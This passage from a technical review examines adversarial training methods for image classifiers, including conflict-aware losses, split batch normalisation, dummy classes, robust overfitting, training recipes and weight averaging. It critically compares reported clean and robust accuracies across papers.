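Their theorem says that $\mu$ has an upper bound that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial gradient is approximately $g_c + H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the clean gradient changes with each pixel value. Substituting this into the definition gives

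$$\mu \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|H\delta\|^2 - \big(\|g_a\| - \|g_c\|\big)^2\Big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\delta\|^2.$$

The bound allows conflict to grow with the budget but does not guarantee that it will. The 2024 preprint *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* tested the relationship by training a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 2s. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. The paper concludes that the conflict harms both. But a larger budget also makes the task harder, which would lower accuracy even if the gradients did not conflict.

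On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CA-AT with $\gamma = 0.8$ raised clean accuracy to 86.59%, from 82.39% with an equally weighted sum of the two losses. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 47.03% to 74.42%, which is hard to believe because the CA-AT model still had 70.33% accuracy under PGD when the attack budget was four times as large. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the preprint reports an accuracy of only 35.17% for CA-AT and gives no figure for the baseline. The CA-AT model has 3.7 points higher clean accuracy and 11.6 points lower AutoAttack accuracy than the PGD-AT runs in the RAAT paper, which used the same network but different training settings.

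Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 increased CA-AT's clean accuracy to 90.09% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%, a loss of about three points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. Xue and colleagues also show that CA-AT reduces $\mu$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the AutoAttack figures are a fair measure of robustness, less conflict came with less robustness, probably because the model learned less of one task.

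### A penalty that pulls in one direction

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, look at a different pair of gradients. They start from a loss with three terms:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}(z, z').$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the network's late-layer activation vectors for the clean and the attacked image, Dist is the cosine distance, and $\gamma$ is now the weight of this consistency penalty. The conflict they measure is between the penalty and the two classification terms together, whereas Xue and colleagues measure it between clean and adversarial classification.

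With this loss, the similarity of the two gradients stayed near zero during training, and more than 40% of the weights had gradients of opposite sign. Waseda and colleagues interpret this as conflict. But two unrelated gradients would give much the same result, because in a space with millions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular and about half of their components have opposite signs.

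Their method, AR-AT, makes three main changes to the loss. The first is a stop-gradient. The original penalty moves the two representations towards each other. If one entry is 10 for the clean image and 6 for the attacked image, the penalty lowers the 10 and raises the 6. Waseda and colleagues call the lowering of the 10 corruption, because it draws the clean representation towards a damaged one. The stop-gradient treats the clean representation $z$ as a constant in the penalty's gradient, so the penalty only pushes the 6 up. The clean representation can still shift, because both images pass through the same weights.

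The conflict was strong when training used only the part of the penalty that moves the clean representation, and it mostly disappeared when training used only the part that moves the attacked representation. This is better evidence than the near-zero similarity of the full penalty because it shows that one half of the penalty opposes classification.

The second change is a predictor, a small network of two linear layers that is trained to output $z$ when given $z'$. The penalty compares the predictor's output, instead of $z'$, with the clean representation $z$. An image's attacked representation varies between epochs along with the perturbation. The predictor can account for some of this variation, so the classifier's weights need to change less. The predictor also makes the penalty more lenient, since $z'$ can differ from $z$ as long as the predictor can recover $z$ from it.

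### Split batch normalisation

The third change is to batch normalisation. During training, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the means and deviations to use at test time. If a channel averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, the running average for a mixture of both is about 2, which matches neither. Waseda and colleagues call this the mixture distribution problem.

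AR-AT therefore has two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean and one for attacked images, while both share all other weights. One training step runs as follows:

1. Attack each image with ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. Pass the attacked images through the main normalisation layers and the clean images through the auxiliary ones.
3. Compute both cross-entropies and the one-directional penalty on the predictor's output.
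4. Update the weights to lower the total.

At test time, every image goes through the main layers, so the method doesn't need to detect whether an image has been attacked. The full method also sets $\alpha$ to the clean training accuracy of the previous epoch and $\beta$ to $1-\alpha$, and applies the penalty to several late layers.

Using the auxiliary normalisation layers at test time instead raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 from 87.93% to 92.84%, about as high as after normal training, but lowers accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.13% to 1.98%. The convolution weights are the same in both cases, so they can evidently support this higher clean accuracy, and the normalisation layers determine whether the network is accurate or robust.

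Another experiment varied how many layers the clean and adversarial branches shared. With the original penalty, separate networks did better than shared weights, but AR-AT did slightly better when the branches shared their layers. The AR-AT result is evidence against the broad claim that the two tasks interfere in the weights, at least once each has its own normalisation.

### Does removing the conflict raise accuracy?

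Waseda and colleagues tested the three changes separately and together on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The last column gives the average similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss.

| Changes to the original loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 48.89% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 48.57% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
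| Predictor | 83.49% | 48.22% | – | 0.00 |
| Split normalisation | 84.35% | 51.34% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Stop-gradient and predictor | 83.00% | 49.14% | – | 0.63 |
| Stop-gradient and split normalisation | 85.51% | 51.46% | 49.30% | 0.59 |
| Predictor and split normalisation | 84.07% | 50.79% | – | 0.00 |
| All three | 86.29% | 52.40% | – | 0.52 |

Higher gradient similarity does not consistently come with higher accuracy. The stop-gradient alone raised the similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, the highest value in the table, but clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3. Split normalisation alone hardly changed the similarity but raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.4 points each. On WideResNet-34-10, split normalisation lowered the similarity from 0.03 to 0.01 and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 6.1 points.

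Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty. Clean and attacked representations then move further apart, which makes the mixed statistics worse, so the benefit appears only with split normalisation. The results fit this explanation. With split normalisation, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 5 points on CIFAR-100, with little or no change in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100.

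These gains could also come from the weaker penalty rather than from reduced conflict, because a penalty that no longer acts on clean representations leaves the network freer to classify clean images well. Repeating the experiment with the original two-way penalty at a lower weight would help separate the two explanations. If clean accuracy rose just as much while the similarity stayed near zero, removing the conflict would not explain the gains.

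Neither diagnosis explains why plain PGD-AT loses clean accuracy. PGD-AT has no consistency penalty that could conflict with classification, and it trains only on attacked images, so its normalisation statistics do not mix clean and attacked images. The unmodified loss in the first row of the table, which adds clean images and a consistency penalty, does no better than the PGD-AT runs in the RAAT paper. The AR-AT experiments do explain why these additions help so little.

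Waseda and colleagues applied the same reasoning to TRADES, adding the stop-gradient, split normalisation and a cross-entropy term for attacked images. Clean accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 48.5%. Without split normalisation, clean accuracy was 80.90%, and without the stop-gradient it was 82.13%.

Full AR-AT improves on their own PGD-AT baseline in every setting:

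| Dataset | Network | PGD-AT: clean | AR-AT: clean | PGD-AT: AutoAttack | AR-AT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.77% | 87.82% | 42.42% | 49.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.06% | 90.89% | 46.26% | 50.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.82% | 67.51% | 19.50% | 23.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 59.83% | 72.51% | 23.94% | 24.18% |

The ResNet-18 baseline for AR-AT on CIFAR-10 is weak, with AutoAttack accuracy 4.3 points below that of the PGD-AT runs in the RAAT paper. Against those runs, AR-AT gains 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 points under AutoAttack. The clean gain is still about half of the usual clean loss, and far more than RAAT's 0.8 points.

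### Separate learners with merged weights

If sharing a network is the problem, another solution is to use a separate network for each task. Some older methods do this with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. In LBGAT, a second network trains on clean images, and the robust network learns to match that network's outputs when given attacked versions of the images. Waseda and colleagues found that their modified TRADES performs about as well as LBGAT, and suggest that LBGAT works because separate networks avoid both the conflict and the mixed statistics.

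Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, use two networks during training but end up with one. The idea comes from Generalist, which they published in 2023. Two learners with the same architecture specialise in clean and attacked images, and a third set of weights, the global learner, slowly averages them. In each training step, the trainer:

1. attacks a batch of images and updates the adversarial learner $\theta_1$ on the attacked versions;
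2. updates the clean learner $\theta_2$ on the unaltered images;
3. updates the global learner with

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the share of the adversarial learner;

4. after a set starting point $t'$, copies $\theta_g$ into both learners once every $c$ steps.

Suppose one weight is 2 in the adversarial learner, 4 in the clean learner and 2.5 in the global learner. With equal shares, the mixture is 3, and the global weight moves from 2.5 to 2.5005. Copying starts only at $t'$ because the learners are unreliable early on. It keeps them from drifting apart, which matters because an average of two very different networks usually works badly. Each learner can have its own optimiser, learning rate and augmentation.

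With ten attack steps, the clean learner adds one forward-backward pass per batch to the 11 of PGD-AT, which increases computing time by about 9%. The increase is small because only one learner trains on adversarial examples. Memory use rises more, since the trainer must store three sets of weights and two optimisers. Only the global learner is kept at test time, so the deployed model is no larger than usual.

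Wang, Mo and colleagues report that Generalist significantly reduces the trade-off compared with baseline methods, using only the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They also prove that the merged model has a lower expected error if the separate learners are well trained. Because the proof depends on that condition, it does not settle the disputed question of how well one set of weights can serve both tasks.

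If the trainer copied the global weights back after every step, both learners would always start from the same point. With plain gradient descent and equal learning rates, the mixture would then move along $\gamma g_a + (1-\gamma) g_c$, exactly as in training on a weighted sum of the two losses. Any benefit from separation must therefore come from the many steps that the learners take on their own between copies. The running average in step 3 is also a form of weight averaging, which can improve adversarial training without a second learner, so a fair test of separation would give the baseline the same averaging.

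### A second label for attacked images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attribute the interference to the labels. Nearly all adversarial training trains the network to give an adversarially perturbed image of a cat the same label as a clean one. They argue that this requirement is too strict for some images and forces two inconsistent tasks into one class.

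Their evidence comes from four ResNet-18 models that they trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. They attacked the test images with PGD-10 and counted how many of the models failed on each. For more than 80% of the images, the models all succeeded or all failed, and up to 40% of the images fooled all four. Images that fooled one model were much more likely than the rest to fool the other three.

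The overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Each model failed on 46% to 48% of the attacked images, so if the failures were independent, all four models would fail together on only about 5%. The overlap does not show that the label is at fault, because some images are harder than others and the models share an architecture and a training set. The count also includes images that the models misclassify even without an attack, which make up 17% to 22% of the test set for each model.

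More importantly, the experiment measured failures on test images, so it cannot show that a network is unable to learn attacked images under their original labels. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES could fit attacked training images almost perfectly even when the labels were random. The network may therefore be failing to generalise to new images, a problem that more data or a larger network might reduce.

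To relax the labels, their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for every original class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. If "cat" is class 4, its dummy is class 14. The prediction at test time takes two steps:

1. Find the output with the highest score among all 20.
2. If its number is above 10, subtract 10.

So an answer of 14 becomes 4, and the system reports "cat" either way. The network can put clean and attacked cats in separate classes without changing the final answer.

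For a clean image, the training target is 0.75 for the original class and 0.25 for its dummy. For an attacked image, the default target is 1 for the dummy. With equal weights on clean and attacked images, the loss for an image of class $y$ out of $C$ classes is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[0.75 \log p_y(x) + 0.25 \log p_{y+C}(x)\Big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{y+C}(x').$$

The 0.25 links the original and dummy classes. In an early trial, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave clean images only the original label and attacked images only the dummy label. The model did surprisingly well on clean images and under PGD-10, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack because it had learned to recognise the training attack instead of becoming robust.

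DUCAT begins late in training, at epoch 105 of 130 on CIFAR-10, and adds about 13% to the training time per epoch on average. The table gives results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Base method | Clean: base | Clean: with DUCAT | AutoAttack: base | AutoAttack: with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.67% | 77.74% | 47.62% | 48.17% |
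| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 56.56% | 70.71% | 25.02% | 25.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 55.39% | 55.41% | 24.51% | 25.23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-AT | 46.32% | 56.18% | 17.07% | 18.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 46.75% | 46.90% | 16.60% | 17.27% |

Adding DUCAT to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 raises clean accuracy by 5.9 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points, much more than any consistency penalty does. The AutoAttack gain depends on what the attacker knows. Wang, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees all the outputs but doesn't know which dummy belongs to which class. An attack may therefore stop once it has changed the prediction from "cat" to "dummy cat", which the mapping turns back into "cat". An attack adapted to the dummy classes would not stop there.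 When the researchers had PGD-10 target randomly chosen classes instead, the average gain in robust accuracy over the four base methods disappeared.

DUCAT's gain in clean accuracy may come simply from adding a cross-entropy term for clean images, rather than from the dummy classes. PGD-AT, MART and Consistency-AT have no such term, and DUCAT gives them one for the last part of training. TRADES already has one, and adding DUCAT barely changes its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and lowers it on CIFAR-10. If the dummy classes relieved a real conflict between clean and adversarial learning, TRADES should benefit too. Adding clean images to PGD-AT over the same final epochs, with the ordinary ten classes, would show how much of the gain the dummy classes contribute.

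## The view that the training recipe accounts for most of the gains

Some researchers think that most of the improvement that papers credit to new losses comes from the training recipe, which covers the learning rate, the stopping point and every other choice apart from the method itself. A new method usually comes with its own recipe, while the PGD-AT figure beside it often comes from an older paper that used a different one. Many comparisons, including the one between DUCAT and PGD-AT, therefore test a change of method and a change of recipe together.

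### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Recipes for CIFAR-10 often start at 0.1 and divide the rate by ten once or twice late in training. Rice and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, lowered the rate after epochs 100 and 150, and tested the network throughout. Its robust error under PGD-10 reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

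They found the same pattern on other datasets and with TRADES. The "best" columns below give results for the saved model with the lowest robust error, and the "end" columns give averages over the last five epochs. The budget is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Method | Clean error: best | Clean error: end | Robust error (PGD): best | Robust error (PGD): end |
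|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD-AT | 10.2% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 13.9% | 13.4% | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 15.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 47.3% | 45.9% | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 37.0% | 50.5% | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Clean error is slightly lower at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint, except on ImageNet. Early stopping therefore protects robustness but gives up some clean accuracy. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* describes this as a choice between a more robust model and a more accurate one.

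The loss can be larger than in this table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. Clean accuracy was 81.61% at the most robust checkpoint and 84.67% at the end of training, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.51% to 42.31%. About three points of this network's apparent loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training therefore depend on when training stops. A recipe that prevented robust overfitting might recover those points.

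### The comparison with TRADES

The TRADES paper reported robust errors under PGD-20 of 53.0% for PGD-AT and 43.4% for TRADES. With the same attack, Rice and colleagues measured 42.3% for their early-stopped PGD-AT model. They also tested both models with their own, slightly stronger attack and measured 43.2% for PGD-AT and 45.0% for TRADES. Their introduction compares PGD-AT's 43.2% with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which mixes the two attacks and understates PGD-AT's lead. The early-stopped PGD-AT model's clean error was also two points lower than that of TRADES.

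TRADES depended on early stopping. Its published model came from just after the first drop in the learning rate, and when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The original comparison was therefore between an early-stopped TRADES model and a PGD-AT model trained without early stopping.

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" concludes that early stopping can match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD-AT. This claim goes further than the paper's evidence, since the detailed comparison is with TRADES and the attacks are all forms of PGD. But the evidence shows that a nine-point gain can disappear when the baseline gets a better training recipe.

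None of the other usual remedies for overfitting worked better on its own than early stopping, which gave a robust error of 46.9% in tests with PreActResNet-18. When training ran to the end, the error was 48.8% with Cutout, 49.1% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and 53.0% and 55.2% with two penalties on large weights. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not help either, because their best checkpoints were worse than those of the schedule with sudden drops.

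### Choosing the checkpoint on test data

Early stopping requires choosing a saved checkpoint. If researchers pick the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, they use the test set both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The measured robust accuracy is then slightly too high, because part of the chosen checkpoint's lead comes from luck on those images. TRADES and the 43.2% for PGD-AT both relied on this kind of selection.

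Rice and colleagues urge researchers to use a validation set instead, which is a set of images kept out of both training and the final test. They held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used the robust error on those to decide when to stop training. The chosen model had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

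The 0.2-point difference is much smaller than the eight points lost to robust overfitting, but it is close to the size of some claimed improvements, such as RPAT's 0.28-point gain in clean accuracy over PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. A comparison is also unfair if only one method's checkpoint is chosen on test data.

### Settings that differ between papers

Even without early stopping, the PGD-AT model of Rice and colleagues was more robust than the original of Mądry and colleagues, so the two differed in other ways as well. This led Pang, Yang and colleagues to compare the settings of 21 published defences on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020).

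The recipes had little in common. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, the batch size ranged from 32 to 256, and only two of the 21 papers stopped training early. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, was 0.0001 in four papers, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

To see how much such choices matter, they trained PGD-AT models, changing one setting at a time. The default recipe used a weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 110 epochs, with the learning rate falling at epochs 100 and 105. They kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives the change from the default in percentage points.

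| Change to the default recipe | Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 | WideResNet-34-10 | −0.20 | −7.15 | −5.76 |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | WideResNet-34-10 | +0.07 | −4.52 | −3.47 |
| Stored normalisation statistics in the attack | WideResNet-34-10 | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Batches of 64 | ResNet-18 | −2.44 | −2.27 | – |
| Batches of 512 | ResNet-18 | +0.88 | −2.89 | – |
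| Adam optimiser instead of SGD | ResNet-18 | +0.68 | −4.71 | −4.47 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | ResNet-18 | +0.21 | +0.64 | +0.69 |
| Attack stopped early, as in FAT | ResNet-18 | +4.00 | −0.93 | −1.91 |

Weight decay has by far the largest effect on robustness in this table. Two papers that use the same loss but different weight decay could report AutoAttack results almost six points apart. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the decision boundary and found wider margins around the images with a suitable weight decay. The effect of batch size mostly disappeared once they scaled the learning rate in proportion to batch size.

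The row on normalisation statistics describes a detail that few papers discuss. While the trainer runs PGD, the batch-normalisation layers can use either the statistics of the current batch or the stored running averages. With batch statistics, every step of the attack also updates the stored averages, so half-finished attacks influence the values that the network later uses at test time. Pang and colleagues think this blurs the statistics. Switching to the stored averages raised clean accuracy on all six networks they tried, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points. The clean-accuracy gain is at least as large as that of RAAT over PGD-AT on ResNet-18, and it requires no new loss.

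### PGD-AT and TRADES under one recipe

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with the same variations in its settings. All the models below are WideResNet-34-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Weight decay | Statistics in the attack | PGD-AT: clean | PGD-AT: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Batch | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
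| 0.0005 | Batch | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |
| 0.0005 | Stored | 87.38% | 51.93% | 85.48% | 53.80% |

When both methods use the same recipe, as in each row, TRADES has 1.6 to 2.0 points lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT and 1.6 to 2.2 points higher AutoAttack accuracy. But TRADES originally used a weight decay of 0.0002 with stored statistics, which in this rerun gave 85.17% clean accuracy and 51.54% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT with the settings of Rice and colleagues, in the second row, has higher accuracy on both measures. So the finding that plain PGD-AT equals or beats TRADES also came partly from the recipe, which put TRADES at a disadvantage.

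The retrained TRADES model reached the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard for models trained without extra data. It averaged 53.94% over five runs, ahead of several newer methods that had overtaken the original TRADES model. However, Pang and colleagues retrained only TRADES and took the other scores from released models. The newer methods might also have improved with a better weight decay, so the result shows that the ranking was unreliable but not what the correct ranking is.

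Weight decay, which has the largest effect on robustness, changes clean accuracy by less than half a point on WideResNet-34-10. It can still help reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because a trainer can trade the extra robustness for clean accuracy. In the original TRADES experiments on ResNet-18, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 2.4. A better weight decay raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.3 points when the attack used stored statistics. If the trade-off were similar on the wider network and under AutoAttack, a trainer could combine the better weight decay with a lower $\beta$ and gain roughly three points of clean accuracy with no net loss of robustness.

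### Weight averaging

Weight averaging changes which weights the researcher evaluates after training. SGD makes noisy updates, so the last weights partly reflect the last few batches. The trainer therefore keeps a second copy of the weights, $\varphi$, and after every update of the trained weights $\theta$ sets

$$\varphi \leftarrow \gamma\varphi + (1-\gamma)\theta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, each update moves the copy one thousandth of the way towards the current weights. The copy mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, which is between two and three epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is a variant that takes a plain average of weights saved at intervals. Both methods need memory for one more set of weights but hardly any extra computation.

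The usual explanation for the benefit of stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is that the averaged weights lie in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) proves that SWA halves an upper bound on the generalisation error, the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The error itself may not halve, so the measurements are more informative.

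Wang, Li and colleagues found that weight averaging raised the clean accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.61% to 83.50% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 47.51% to 49.89%. On WideResNet-34-10, the gains were 1.3 and 0.7 points. These figures compare the best checkpoints. By the end of training, the AutoAttack accuracy of the averaged PreActResNet-18 had fallen to 43.83%, because an average of overfitted weights is overfitted too. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports the same decline, but finds that averaging still helps when extra training data has removed robust overfitting, so the benefit of averaging cannot come only from delaying the decline.

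### Softer targets from teacher networks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA, which smooths the weights, with knowledge distillation, which smooths the outputs. The method is now known as KD+SWA. Their code first trains one network normally and another with PGD-AT, then trains a new network on the labels and the outputs of these two teachers. If a teacher assigns an image a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", training pushes the new network less strongly towards full confidence in "cat" than the label alone would.

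Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, suggest that softer targets help because a fully confident label is partly wrong for an ambiguous attacked image, which resembles the argument behind Temporal Ensembling. If an attack makes a group of nearly identical cat images ambiguous, so that the right label for each is "cat" with a probability of 0.9, then labelling all of them "cat" is equivalent to mislabelling about 10% of the group. A network that trains for long enough memorises those errors.

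They also prove a lower bound on this label noise that grows with the perturbation budget. The proof assumes that the true-class probability curves upwards in every direction around the image. This assumption fails where that probability peaks, as it may at a typical image of a class, so the theorem provides only weak support.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Dong, Liu and Shang, who attacked a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and then trained a network on them in the normal way. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation budget was large, such as 16/255, but not when they added random noise instead, even at 80/255. The direction of an adversarial perturbation evidently matters, and overfitting can occur even when the attack stays fixed during training.

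Chen and colleagues report that KD+SWA raises clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across several datasets and training methods. Wang, Li and colleagues report smaller gains in clean accuracy over early-stopped PGD-AT on CIFAR-10: 2.5 points with PreActResNet-18 and 1.1 with WideResNet-34-10. On the smaller network, weight averaging alone produced most of this gain.

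Distillation makes more difference at the end of training. On the smaller network, the final KD+SWA model had 84.48% clean accuracy, almost the same as fully trained PGD-AT, and 49.37% AutoAttack accuracy, higher than early-stopped PGD-AT. The trainer no longer has to give up clean accuracy to avoid robust overfitting. This is strong evidence for the recipe view if distillation counts as part of the recipe, though it is more than a change of settings because two teachers must be trained first.

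### Rebalancing the trainer and the attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a loss of balance between the two sides of the min-max problem. At a high learning rate, the trainer can fit only some of the attacked images, and robust accuracy stays roughly level. A lower rate lets the trainer make finer adjustments and memorise attacks that used to succeed. In their experiments, robust overfitting began whenever they lowered the rate, and it did not occur during training when they kept the rate constant.

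They explain the harm of memorising attacks through non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat. After the learning rate drops, the network learns to associate this pattern with the label "cat". An attacker can then exploit this memorised association by adding the same pattern to a test image of a dog, which the network may classify as a cat.

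Several measurements fit this account. The researchers collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. Without a drop in the learning rate, later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. After a drop, they classified most of them correctly. Mistakes also became more symmetrical. If attacks on training images had often made the network mistake cats for dogs before the drop, attacks on test images more often made it mistake dogs for cats afterwards.

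Robust overfitting does not seem to require a drop in the learning rate. Dong, Liu and Shang observed it at a constant rate, in runs of more than 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues saw it on SVHN before the first drop, and suggested that their initial rate of 0.01 was already low enough. Lowering the rate may therefore speed up overfitting that would eventually occur anyway. This would still fit the claim that memorised attacks cause the damage.

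The resulting method, ReBAT, weakens the trainer in two ways after the drop. It divides the learning rate by a smaller factor than the usual ten, and it trains with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\varphi(x')\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the output of the current weights and $p_\varphi$ that of the averaged ones. The penalty discourages the network from moving quickly away from its own recent average, and a steadier network in turn improves the average. A variant called ReBAT++ also strengthens the attacker by raising the perturbation budget after the drop.

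Preventing robust overfitting does not by itself recover clean accuracy. ReBAT nearly eliminated robust overfitting on PreActResNet-18, where its AutoAttack accuracy was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training. But its clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was 81.86%, only 0.25 points above that of early-stopped PGD-AT, and on WideResNet-34-10 it was 1.1 points below PGD-AT's. ReBAT++ had clean accuracy about three points lower than ReBAT's on each network, with little or no extra robustness under AutoAttack.

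ReBAT is also partly a method as well as a recipe, since its KL term is a consistency penalty. But the learning-rate change works without that term. When Wang, Li and colleagues divided the rate by two instead of the usual ten and kept the ordinary PGD-AT loss, the averaged model overfitted only slightly, and its best robust accuracy was higher than with the larger drop.

### What a new term adds to a strong recipe

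Researchers who propose new losses can accept these findings and still defend their methods because, as Pang and colleagues point out, a poor recipe can also hide a real improvement. They can test for one by adding the new term to a strong recipe and measuring the difference. Wang and Liu did something similar when they added RPAT to four existing methods, as did Chen and colleagues when they added distillation and SWA to both TRADES and PGD-AT.

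FAT shows why it is useful to compare methods under the same recipe. Its original comparison took the baseline figures from earlier papers, but Pang and colleagues trained both FAT and the baseline with one recipe. In their tests, stopping the attack early raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 by 3.2 to 4.0 points, depending on when they allowed the attack to grow stronger, so the recipe does not explain FAT's clean gain. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

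The recipe studies also do not readily account for the gains of AR-AT, which had 4.9 points higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the PGD-AT runs in the RAAT paper and was also more robust. On ResNet-18 and the similar PreActResNet-18, stored statistics added about one point of clean accuracy and weight averaging added about two. Together they would add only about three points even if the gains added up fully, and Pang and colleagues found that the effects of combined settings usually do not.

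Other gains are smaller when measured against a stronger baseline. ReBAT uses weight averaging, so PGD-AT with weight averaging is a fairer comparison than plain PGD-AT. ReBAT gains 3.6 points under AutoAttack and 0.25 points of clean accuracy over plain PGD-AT on PreActResNet-18. Compared with PGD-AT with weight averaging, it gains only 1.2 points under AutoAttack and loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy.

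A method's measured gain can depend on when training stops, even when both models use the same averaging and augmentation. Wang, Li and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 with weight averaging and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. Adding the rest of ReBAT raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.1 points at the end of training. Clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points at the best checkpoint but fell by 0.9 points at the end.

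## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

A method can raise a model's accuracy under PGD without making the model more robust. True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a mistake. An attack can miss some harmful perturbations, so measured accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A new loss can therefore raise measured accuracy by making these perturbations harder to find without removing them.

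### How PGD misses perturbations that exist

PGD depends on the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes that gradient vanish or point in a useless direction, PGD fails, but an attacker who searches in another way still succeeds. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Wang and Liu note that most of the older alternatives to adversarial training, such as filtering the input or adding randomness, relied on it. Attacks adapted to those defences defeated them.

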